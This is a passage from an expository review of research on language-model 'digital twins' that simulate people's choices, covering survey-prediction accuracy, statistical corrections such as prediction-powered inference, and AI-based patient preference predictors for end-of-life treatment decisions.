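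The German panel includes many migrants and refugees alongside lifelong residents, and these differences between people may also raise the correlation. Suppose twins' answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If real people's answers also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71, but if people are more alike and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls to 0.45. The 0.59 correlation is also the best result from 60 combinations of model and method, and selecting the best will have raised it somewhat.

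Inconsistent answers are unlikely to explain the gap by themselves. If a person's answers to the same question correlate at ρ from one occasion to the next, even a perfect model of her stable views can't correlate with a single answer at more than √ρ. For noise alone to reduce 0.59 to 0.20, ρ would have to be about 0.12 or lower, meaning that people answered almost at random. A weaker language model is not a good explanation either, because Kinzinger and Hartmann used fairly small models that run on a single graphics processor.

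Some other high correlations were calculated across the questions that one person answered, not across people. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated theirs this way. Suppose the nurse rates honesty 7, family 6, fame 2 and living abroad 1, while the average nurse rates them 6, 6, 3 and 2. A twin that gave only the average ratings would have a correlation of 0.99 with hers. When Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for classic experiments on judgment, most of those across people were below 0.30, while those within each person were medium to large.

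### Too little variation

In 94% of the outcomes Peng and colleagues studied, the twins' answers varied less than people's. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) that found the same loss of variation within identity groups when language models stand in for people. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, notes that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

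A model can make a group look more uniform than it is by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of nurses with a certain background would refuse a distant job and 40% would take it. A model given only their background gets the most predictions right, 60%, by predicting that every nurse will refuse. If it drew answers at random in the correct proportions, the group would look realistic, but only 52% of the individual predictions would be right.

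Low variation can therefore be appropriate when the aim is to predict one person. As with partial pooling, an estimate should stay near the average when there is little evidence. If twins' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with real people's answers but vary just as much, their average squared error is 1.6 times the variance of the real answers. Predicting the average answer for everyone would reduce the error to the variance itself. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, Qwen 3's twins varied almost exactly as much as real people, but they would have come closer to individuals' answers if they had varied less.

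The loss of spread matters to anyone who uses twins to learn how people in a population differ, or who hopes to find the unusual nurse among them. Building twins from more personal data reduces the loss. In Park and colleagues' new analysis, twins built from demographic data had 70% of the real spread, and twins built from interviews and surveys had 87%.

Twins' opinions can also follow political ideology more closely than real people's do. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 among demographic twins, and 0.38 among twins built from interviews and surveys. A conservative nurse who disagrees with other conservatives on some issues may get a twin that agrees with them on nearly everything.

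Simulated twins match some people better than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues' more detailed twins had smaller accuracy gaps by education and income than their demographic twins. The detailed twins' gaps were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

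### Assistants behave less like people

*Post-training* turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons through problems. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models' predictions of human behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each of these responses.

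In almost every comparison, the original model predicted people better than the assistant made from it did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations of Qwen models. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers removes some human biases and rules of thumb from its predictions.

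Zhang and Ma tested simulated twins on a scenario about whether to accept a vaccine. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse, but across five models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins did. In another task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an irrelevant number, which usually influences their guess. With three of the models, more than 90% of the twins gave the correct answer.

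A twin without the nurse's biases may not reveal what she values. When it gives the correct number of countries, that answer comes from the model's knowledge, not hers. If its answers also show no fear of a risk that frightens her, an observer can't tell whether the difference corrects a mistake or replaces one of her values.

Further training can also improve predictions of behaviour. In tasks it had not trained on, Centaur predicted responses better than the model it came from by 0.28 standard deviations. But Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur performed worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

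Binz and colleagues also added facts about each participant, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. Adding them changed the fit by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. This may be because each transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses in the same experiment, so background facts had little to add. The test also used much less personal information than a two-hour interview provides, so it doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' survey results.

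### Sounding like someone and judging like them

A twin can also imitate how someone talks. *TwinVoice*, a benchmark by Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), tests whether models can pick a person's or fictional character's real reply from four options. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the majority vote of human judges. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot from ten years of one researcher's messages and asked his friends and colleagues to tell the chatbot from him. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that could be due to chance.

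Ye and colleagues tested whether simulated twins share people's judgments, using recorded video calls between strangers who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. The researchers built twins of 710 people from their other calls, then had the twins of each pair talk. A model's ratings based on these artificial conversations had a correlation of 0.28 with how much the real pair liked each other, compared with 0.32 when the model used the real calls, so the artificial conversations contained useful information.

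The twins were much worse at telling which of the two people had liked the other more. They were right in only 53–54% of pairs, which could be chance. They also rated partners about 4.4 out of 7 on average, while real people gave 6.0. Giving a twin its owner's ratings of earlier partners corrected the average, but the twin then relied heavily on those ratings. Training the twins to talk more like their owners didn't help.

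These calls at least produced a real reaction to another person, although the stakes were low. Most of the other tests used attitude or personality questions, small games or puzzles. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that even Park and colleagues' test compares recorded answers and does not follow people's behaviour over time.

The German panel comes closer to life decisions because it covers jobs, homes and migration. But its questions are about the lives people already have, and the twins were given other facts about those same lives. A model given the facts that the nurse works at the hospital in her home town and sees her parents every Sunday can correctly answer that she has a short commute, without being able to predict that she would turn down the distant hospital or explain why. None of these studies gave a twin only what people had said before a big life decision and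 then compared its choice with theirs.

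## Simulated people as substitutes for real life choices

Suppose an observer shows the nurse's twin 10,000 imaginary job offers and gives the twin's answers to an IRL algorithm as demonstrations. By the square-root rule, the standard error of the estimate would fall to about 0.02, compared with 0.7 after ten choices. But that error measures only how well the algorithm has learned the twin's answers. If the nurse would have answered differently, the algorithm will have precisely estimated a reward function that isn't the nurse's.

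### What a simulator can add

A result called the *data-processing inequality* limits how much anyone can learn about a person from simulated choices. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use it to explain why language models often get worse when they train on their own output. The same reasoning applies to the nurse. Let V be her values, K everything the simulator has to work with (its training data and its prompt), and C its simulated choices. I(V; K) is the number of bits that K reveals about V on average. There are two ways to split up what K and C together reveal about V, and they must give the same total:

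$$I(V;C)+I(V;K\mid C)=I(V;K)+I(V;C\mid K)$$

The last term is the information about the nurse's values that the simulated choices add for someone who already has K. It is zero because the simulator produced the choices from K and random numbers unrelated to the nurse. The second term on the left can't be negative, so I(V; C) can't be larger than I(V; K). If the training data and the prompt contain 3 of the 20 bits needed to find her weights on ten values, a million simulated choices will contain at most 3.

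Treating simulated choices as real can also make an observer confident of something false. In the earlier example, the person may value staying 1 unit more than moving, the same as moving, or 1 unit less. After seeing the person stay once, an ideal simulator would give these hypotheses probabilities of 49%, 33% and 18%, and would predict staying with 57% probability. If it answers 1,000 questions at that rate, an observer who takes the answers for real choices will become almost certain that the person is indifferent, even though the probability of indifference after the one real choice is only 33%. The observer makes this mistake because 57% is closer to the 50% expected from an indifferent person than to the 73% expected from someone who values staying 1 unit more.

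New information has to come from outside the simulator. The nurse could read some of the simulated answers and point out those she would never give, and her corrections would be real evidence. Without such a check, a system that keeps learning from its own output can drift. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own earlier verdicts about whether chatbot answers met a user's unstated requirements. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer in each round until it rejected nearly all of them.

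One reply is that the inequality assumes an observer who can already extract everything the data contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that for observers with limited computing power, computation can create information. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so someone who knows the product learns nothing, in Shannon's sense, from being told the primes. In practice they may learn a lot, because finding the primes could take a computer centuries. Similarly, thousands of nurses may have written about leaving home, but no adviser has time to read all their accounts and work out which of them resemble this nurse.

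This is a good reason to use a simulator, but not to count its answers as demonstrations. Its answers summarise what other people's lives suggest about the nurse, much like the population average in partial pooling. A reward learner can start from that summary and update it with her real choices. It should not count her letters twice, once in the twin's prompt and again as separate evidence.

### A test on real lives

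*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge helps predict real life events. The researchers used records of 65,606 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the survey Kinzinger and Hartmann used for their twins. They wrote out each life as a list of events such as jobs, marriages, births and diagnoses, and fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on 80% of the people. The model then predicted the next event in the other people's lives from everything before it. The table compares this model with two that had no earlier training on text.

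| Model | Correct event | Correct event and age | Average error in age when the event was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Transformer trained only on the panel | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

A transformer is the type of network that language models use, so the last row suggests that earlier training on text helped, although the two networks may also have differed in size. The language model beat the decision trees mostly on timing, since it correctly predicted which event came next only 3.4 percentage points more often.

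Many of these events are not decisions. People don't choose a diagnosis, and military service almost always ends after it starts. The researchers also recorded retirement at 67 for everyone without an earlier retirement date, which makes that event easy to predict. Relationship changes were among the hardest events for the model to fill in when missing or to spot when they came from someone else's life. All the models were less accurate for people aged 20 to 30, when many make their biggest decisions about work and family.

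The 20 types of event do not include moving house, and the records contain no refused offers, so the nurse's decision would be missing. The model also produces a single future for each person without reliable probabilities, which Liu and colleagues consider essential before anyone applies the model to individuals. A reward learner needs them too, because 51% and 99% chances of moving imply very different preferences.

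### Why rare choices are hard to check

To test the nurse's twin on her own big decisions, an observer has to leave those decisions out of its prompt, so fewer remain for building the twin. Suppose she has made ten big decisions and the twin predicts eight of them correctly without having seen them. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would still run from about 44% to 97%. The observer would need many more decisions to narrow this range, but if the nurse had made that many, there would be little need for a twin.

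Testing one decision from each of a thousand people gives a much better estimate of average accuracy. But Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even highly accurate simulated answers aren't a safe replacement for real ones, because the errors may be related to what the researcher wants to measure.

Suppose 60% of nurses whose parents live nearby refuse a distant job, compared with 40% of other nurses. A simulator predicts refusal for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, and mispredicts one nurse in ten in each group. It is 90% accurate and, if the groups are the same size, gets the overall refusal rate exactly right. But it doubles the difference between the groups from 20 to 40 percentage points. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, a reward learner would estimate that having parents nearby adds about 1.7 units to the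 value of staying, when it adds only 0.8.

Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues compared language models with human participants in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A researcher who checked only the well-known effects would have been much too confident in the simulations.

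A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the questions or the published results. Researchers can deal with this by listing every question they care about, choosing some at random and asking real people those questions. The simulator's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the answers. This could work for a survey that varies the pay and distance of imaginary jobs, but researchers can't choose possible marriages or emigrations at random and have people face those decisions in real life.

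People are most likely to want a simulator when real participants are hard to find, which is also when the simulator is hardest to check. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, simulated 900 people in India with particular illnesses, treatments and household resources to study barriers to healthcare. They treat their results as hypotheses to test on real people, and a reward learner could use simulated life choices in the same way. For example, if the twin refuses every job in a large city, the observer can ask the nurse whether they would too.

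### Predicting what characters in novels will do

Novels contain many big decisions, along with long accounts of what led to them. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses novels to build a test called LIFECHOICE, which covers 2,512 decisions by characters in 470 books. A model gets information about a character from before the decision, then picks what the character does next from four options. In one example from *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean has escaped his past and become a respected mayor when he learns that a court is about to convict another man in his place. He can keep silent, help the man escape, look for a legal way out or reveal who he is.

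The researchers used GPT-4 and study guides written by literary experts to find important decisions and the motives behind them. GPT-4 also wrote three wrong options for each decision, all plausible for an ordinary person. Ten students then removed poor questions. Most of the models could not easily handle the full text before a decision, so the researchers tried several ways of shortening it. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models they tested.

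| Information about the character | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 25% |
| Passages retrieved from the book | 28–36% |
| Automatic summary | 38–49% |
| Expert's description | 53–57% |
| Expert's description and retrieved passages | 58–61% |
| Same, with the researchers' search method (CHARMAP) | 61–65% |
| Full text before the decision (two models) | 60% |

CHARMAP first finds the parts of the description that matter for the decision, then uses them to search the book for related passages. Its best accuracy was 65.28%. If the four options are equally likely beforehand and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, a prediction this accurate provides about 0.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the character's choice.

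Human readers did much better, with 92% accuracy when they had the full text, though this is a rough figure from only three students and six novels. With just the profile that CHARMAP produced, the students' accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 64% for GPT-4o. A short profile seems to leave out much of what readers use to predict a character's choice, and the same may happen when researchers summarise a real person's life for a twin. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

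A model's training data may also include the novel, or reviews and essays that discuss the decision. Xu and colleagues tried to keep the model from recalling these texts by excluding very popular books and replacing names with placeholders. They also compared 30 books of varying popularity with 30 published after the model's training data ended. Accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews on a Chinese review site, but it was about the same for less popular books and new ones. This suggests that memory had little effect on most of the results. It is weaker evidence about newer models, whose training data may include more of the books and the test itself.

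The experts' descriptions could give away the answer in another way. The researchers cut off each description at the decision, but the expert who wrote it had read the whole book. Someone who knows that Valjean will give himself up is likely to stress his conscience from the start. This may partly explain why expert descriptions worked better than automatic summaries. Nobody describing the nurse before she decides would know what she will choose.

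Even without leaks, fictional choices are probably easier to predict than real ones. Novelists usually make a character's important decisions follow from their personality, and critics pick out the decisions that best illustrate it. In real life, the nurse may stay because her husband happened to be promoted that week. Few people leave a record of their thoughts as detailed as a novel. Accuracy also varied by genre, from 67% for science fiction to 42% for crime, which the researchers attribute partly to science fiction's more familiar character types.

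### When the simulation changes the choice

A system might help the nurse imagine a future by showing her a simulation of it before she decides. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how this affected 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant named a decision they expected to face in the next year, gave two options and said which they preferred. Most of the decisions concerned education, work or moving.

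Participants then described their lives and hopes, and provided a photograph and a voice recording. A language model wrote the memories of an older self who had taken one of the options 30 years earlier. Participants talked for at least seven minutes with an animated, aged version of themselves that used these memories and a copy of their voice. Some met one future self, some met two, and some also met a third, who had taken an option the system suggested. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought about the decision on their own. The table shows how many people changed their preference.

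| Future selves shown | Change measured | With simulation | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option only | Switched to the first option | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Second option only | Switched to the second option | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both options | Switched between the two | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both options and a new one | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The evidence is weaker for the first two rows than for the others. The article's abstract calls the effect of a single future self significant, but the reported p-values are 0.068 and 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even these may be too low. The percentages in the first row correspond to 7 of 38 people and 3 of 37, which give a p-value of about 0.3 under the test named in the article. The results in the last two rows remain significant when recalculated this way.

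The researchers designed every simulated future to turn out well, and the control group had no conversation at all, so part of the effect may come from hearing good news or from discussing the decision with anyone. The study also recorded people's preferences only immediately afterwards and did not record what they eventually did.

A simulation that influences people's choices is a problem for a system that learns from those choices. Suppose 40% of nurses would move to the city if left alone, and 50% would move after talking to a simulated future self who is content there. A reward learner would infer from the first group of choices that staying is worth about 0.4 units more to them than moving, and from the second that they are indifferent. If it used the second result to build the next simulations, it could push people further towards the city and treat their decisions as confirmation of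 what it had inferred.

Simulations can change people's preferences without distorting them. Someone who chooses to become a professor of bioengineering may have found a career that suits her better than either of her original options. But her choice alone doesn't show whether she discovered something about her values or was persuaded by a pleasant story. A system should at least record what people preferred before the simulation, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did, and which futures it showed them.

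### Combining simulated and real answers

Researchers can use simulated answers without trusting them if they also have some real ones. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, recommend treating people's answers as the standard and a model's as possibly useful extra information. The statistical method behind this is *prediction-powered inference*, which Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply to large surveys. To estimate an average, they calculate

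$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term averages the simulated answers, f, over a large group of N people. The second term corrects that average using a smaller random sample of n people with both a simulated answer and a real one, y.

Suppose researchers want to know how many nurses would accept a certain distant job. They simulate 10,000 nurses, of whom 30% accept, and ask 100 real nurses, of whom 20% accept. The simulator had predicted 32% for those same 100 nurses, which was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 12, or 18%. This is slightly below the survey's 20% because the simulator's predictions suggest that the 100 nurses were a little keener to move than nurses in general.

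The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large, as long as the real sample represents the same population. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise, because the gaps between real and simulated answers then vary less than the real answers do. With unlimited simulated answers and well-scaled predictions, n real people are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people in an ordinary survey, where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. With a correlation of 0.20, about what Peng and colleagues found for their twins, 100 real people are worth about 104. With 0.59, the highest correlation in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, they are worth about 153.

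Predictions with the wrong scale can make the estimate worse. The twins' predictions in the earlier example had an average squared error 1.6 times the variance of the real answers. Using them with answers from 100 people would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 63 people without the twins. Researchers can avoid this by pulling the predictions towards their average before using them.

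Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, using background facts such as age, education and occupation. For estimating averages, statistical models trained on real answers helped as much as adding about 7–12% more participants, while the best language models helped as much as adding less than 3%. The gains were usually smaller for relationships between variables, such as how an answer changes with education. A reward learner mostly needs relationships, such as how the appeal of a job changes with its distance from home.

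Language models have an advantage when there are few real answers to train on. On a question about people's health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. The gains can be larger in experiments. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports one case in which a model's predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would have.

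*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that there is no universal minimum number of real answers, because the number needed depends on factors such as how much people differ and which group the researcher wants to study. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier questions that both people and models answered to predict how hard it will be to correct a model's answers to a new question. This could help plan a survey about job offers, but there are few earlier comparisons between people and models for decisions such as whether to marry.

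The method also works better for groups than for one person. In the earlier example, an observer needed about 510 choices to estimate, with a standard error of 0.1, how much someone valued staying. Even if a twin's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with that person's choices, and the same formula applied, the observer would need more than 330 real choices. With only a few real choices, the correction is unreliable.

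The corrected estimate is also only as good as the real nurses' answers. If the 100 nurses are responding to an imaginary offer, the estimate still needs to be corrected, like any such survey, using what some nurses did when they got a real offer.

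## A test case: treatment decisions at the end of life

Doctors regularly have to act on a guess about what a patient would choose. Suppose a man has a severe stroke and can't speak, and his doctors need to know whether he would want a ventilator. He has never faced this choice, so they have no past decision of his to go by. Researchers have compared predictions by relatives and statistical models with people's own answers to such questions, and have begun to test language models too.

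About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when a key medical decision is needed, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Many of them have not written an *advance directive*, which states what treatment they would want, and the directives that exist are often too vague to settle the decision.

### Choosing as the patient would have chosen

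In many countries, the person who decides for a patient must follow a standard called *substituted judgment*. This person, the *surrogate*, is usually a relative. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that the standard combines a question of fact with a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if he were able to. The moral claim is that the surrogate ought to make the same decision. The nurse may therefore have to refuse a ventilator on her father's behalf even if she thinks it would be best for him. If nobody knows anything about a patient's wishes or values, the surrogate chooses what would benefit him most.

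The question of fact leaves some room for interpretation, because a patient's own choice could have been a mistake. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues would not withhold such drugs now that he is unconscious, because they want to follow his deeper values rather than every choice he would have made. A model trained to match people's answers would learn the fear along with the values.

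### How well relatives guess

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their earlier review of 16 studies. In each study, patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. In one situation, a patient had spent months in a coma after a stroke, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stopped. Across 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

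If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, a prediction that is right 68% of the time provides only about 0.10 bits of the one bit needed. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

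Surrogates seem to rely partly on their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partner to decide much as they would. This is reasonable if couples think alike, but otherwise it can be less accurate than predicting the most common choice for everyone. Suppose 75% of people would refuse a treatment and partners' wishes are unrelated. People who assume their partner agrees with them will be right about 63% of the time, while always predicting refusal will be right 75% of the time.

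People may also go against a patient's known wishes. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older patients and recommended what the surrogate should do. The table shows how often they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

| Patient's advance directive | Patients with dementia | Patients without dementia |
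|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Most recommendations were against treatment even when patients with dementia had asked for it in writing. The participants may have thought that these patients had not foreseen what dementia would be like, or applied their own view of whether such a life is worth prolonging. The cases were imaginary, but a system that learned from records of surrogates' real decisions could mistake the surrogates' values for the patients' values.

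### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these situations were easier than the ones left out.

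The only information the rule uses about the patient is his medical prospects. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is right about those people and wrong about the others, and doctors can't tell from it which are which. Relatives know something about the individual, so combining their judgment with the rule can be more useful than relying on either alone. Suppose 75% of patients in some situation would refuse treatment, and relatives are right 78% of the time whatever the patient wants. If the nurse also says that her father would refuse, the probability that he would is about 91%. If she says he would want treatment, the probability that she is right is only about 54%. The relative and the rule agree in 64% of such cases, and doctors could look for further evidence in the rest.

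Rid and Wendler proposed a more detailed *patient preference predictor* in 2014. According to Funer and Hempeler, it would draw on large surveys that record people's age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and the treatments they would want. Doctors could use its predictions as an aid to discussion, as a default that the surrogate can reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient can override. A predictor might help even if it were no more accurate than relatives, because it could relieve them of some of the burden of deciding. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

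*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) presented the first machine-learning version, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third also used people's values and attitudes. Each model predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

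The hosts of a podcast episode about the study, Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, put the partners' accuracy at around 58%. They also say many partners answered "I don't know", and that facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than questions about their values did. If the researchers counted "I don't know" as wrong, the partners would have scored higher by guessing. If 65% of participants wanted CPR, the models' 70.6% accuracy would be only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

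Pooled data can also mislead when groups have different reasons for the same choice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order telling doctors not to resuscitate them, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A man who avoids signing such an order because he fears that doctors will neglect him might refuse CPR if he trusted them. A model trained on these orders would count his mistrust as a wish for treatment.

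### Training a model on the patient's own words

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on a patient's writing and past choices, which could include emails, blog posts, health records and answers to hypothetical questions. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

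*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples improved the predictions little or not at all. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. Twenty choices therefore contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it. These models were only given the examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning might work better. Either approach would also have required someone to ask the nurse's father 20 such questions before his stroke.

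In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan and colleagues (2024) tested a different ability, which was applying values that had already been stated. They gave a language model descriptions of simulated patients' values and asked it to recommend treatment. Reviewers rated the recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. This shows that a model can apply stated values fairly sensibly, but there was no real patient to disagree with the recommendations. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* also uses artificial patients, whose choices come from a statistical model of real responses.

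Earp and colleagues are more optimistic because Park and colleagues' interview-based twins had a reported accuracy of about 85%. Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor this good would be much better than most relatives. But the 85% is normalised, meaning it is divided by how often people repeat their own answers, and the relatives' 68% is not. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, the relatives' normalised accuracy would also be 85%. The twins answered questions about attitudes and circumstances, many with more than two options, so even a corrected comparison would be weak evidence of how well the twins would predict treatment choices.

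In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts that such a model could add anything. If the patient wrote down what he would want, relatives should read his words and see when he wrote them, to whom, and whether he was joking. If he didn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, in a style that sounds like him. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records and show relatives the relevant passages, with dates and sources.

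The argument works best when a patient made one clear statement or none, but many records will contain only weak clues. Suppose each of ten independent remarks is 1.2 times as likely from someone who would refuse a ventilator as from someone who would accept one. Each remark is weak evidence alone, but together they raise the probability of refusal from 50% to about 86%. Relatives reading the ten passages would find this hard to work out, so a model could be useful in addition to the search. It would have to show which remarks it relied on. Ten remarks from one gloomy week would also count for much less, because they would not be independent.

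### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Some critics object even to accurate statistical predictors. They argue that respecting the nurse's father means deciding for reasons he would have accepted, and that his age, sex and education would not have been his reasons for refusing a ventilator. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment is useful even if nobody knows exactly why. A patient might also prefer an accurate statistical guess to a poor personal one. Rid and Wendler cite evidence that many patients would support using a predictor, and someone who agreed to this in advance would have partly chosen the method himself.

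Funer and Hempeler follow the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence of what the patient wants. A person who signs one makes a decision about his future care, much as the nurse would by signing a contract with the distant hospital. Even an accurate prediction that she would sign would not commit her to the job. On this view, a predictor is most acceptable when the patient left no decision to follow.

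They would therefore put at least as much effort into helping people decide in advance. In a pilot study that Northeastern University describes, 49 of 55 emergency patients completed a conversation about serious illness with an AI voice assistant. But Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes people more likely to receive treatment that matches their goals.

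### Wishes that change with illness

People may want different things once they are ill. Earp and colleagues discuss the objection that patients often predict their own later preferences poorly, which would make advance directives unreliable too. Suppose a model matches 70% of healthy people's answers, and 80% of those people would still give the same answer when ill. If the model's errors are unrelated to who changes their mind, it will be right about what people want when ill only 62% of the time, compared with 80% for a directive written in good health.

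Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the patient's earlier or later wishes matter. Substituted judgment usually relies on the values a patient held when he was last able to decide. If the father always said he would hate to depend on others, but would have come to accept it, the standard favours his earlier view, while Pettigrew's rule would also give the later one some weight. Doctors can't avoid the choice by waiting to ask the patient after he recovers, because the illness and treatment may have changed him.

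Some apparent changes in values are changes in belief. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues studied 1,469 older adults from the same Swiss survey that Starke and colleagues used, and they warn that people often know little about how many patients survive CPR. Someone who would want CPR only if it had at least a 30% chance of success may say yes because she believes the chance is 60%. If she learned that it was 15%, she would say no without having changed her values.

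### Checking predictions without a real answer

All the accuracy figures for relatives and statistical models measure how well predictions match answers to hypothetical questions. The Swiss voters and German employers described earlier show how far such answers can differ from real decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues add that relatives may predict less accurately in a real emergency, when they are distressed and have to absorb complicated medical facts.

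Earp and colleagues accept the problem but point out that it affects every method, and that doctors still have to decide. They recommend comparing all the methods on the same set of answers to hypothetical questions. This is useful but may favour statistical models. A model trained on people's survey answers also learns their misunderstandings, and scores well for reproducing them. A daughter who correctly guesses what her father would want if he understood the odds would be marked wrong if he had answered differently without understanding them.

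Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide, and questioning them again if they recover. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, the researcher on a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, can similarly confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. He hopes eventually to reach an accuracy of about two thirds.

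Checking a model's predictions only against survivors' answers can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose half of patients want treatment and half would refuse it, and a model predicts correctly for 90% of the first group but only 40% of the second. Its true accuracy is 65%. If 30% of the patients who want treatment survive to answer, compared with 5% of those who would refuse it, the model will appear about 83% accurate.

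### From ventilators to careers

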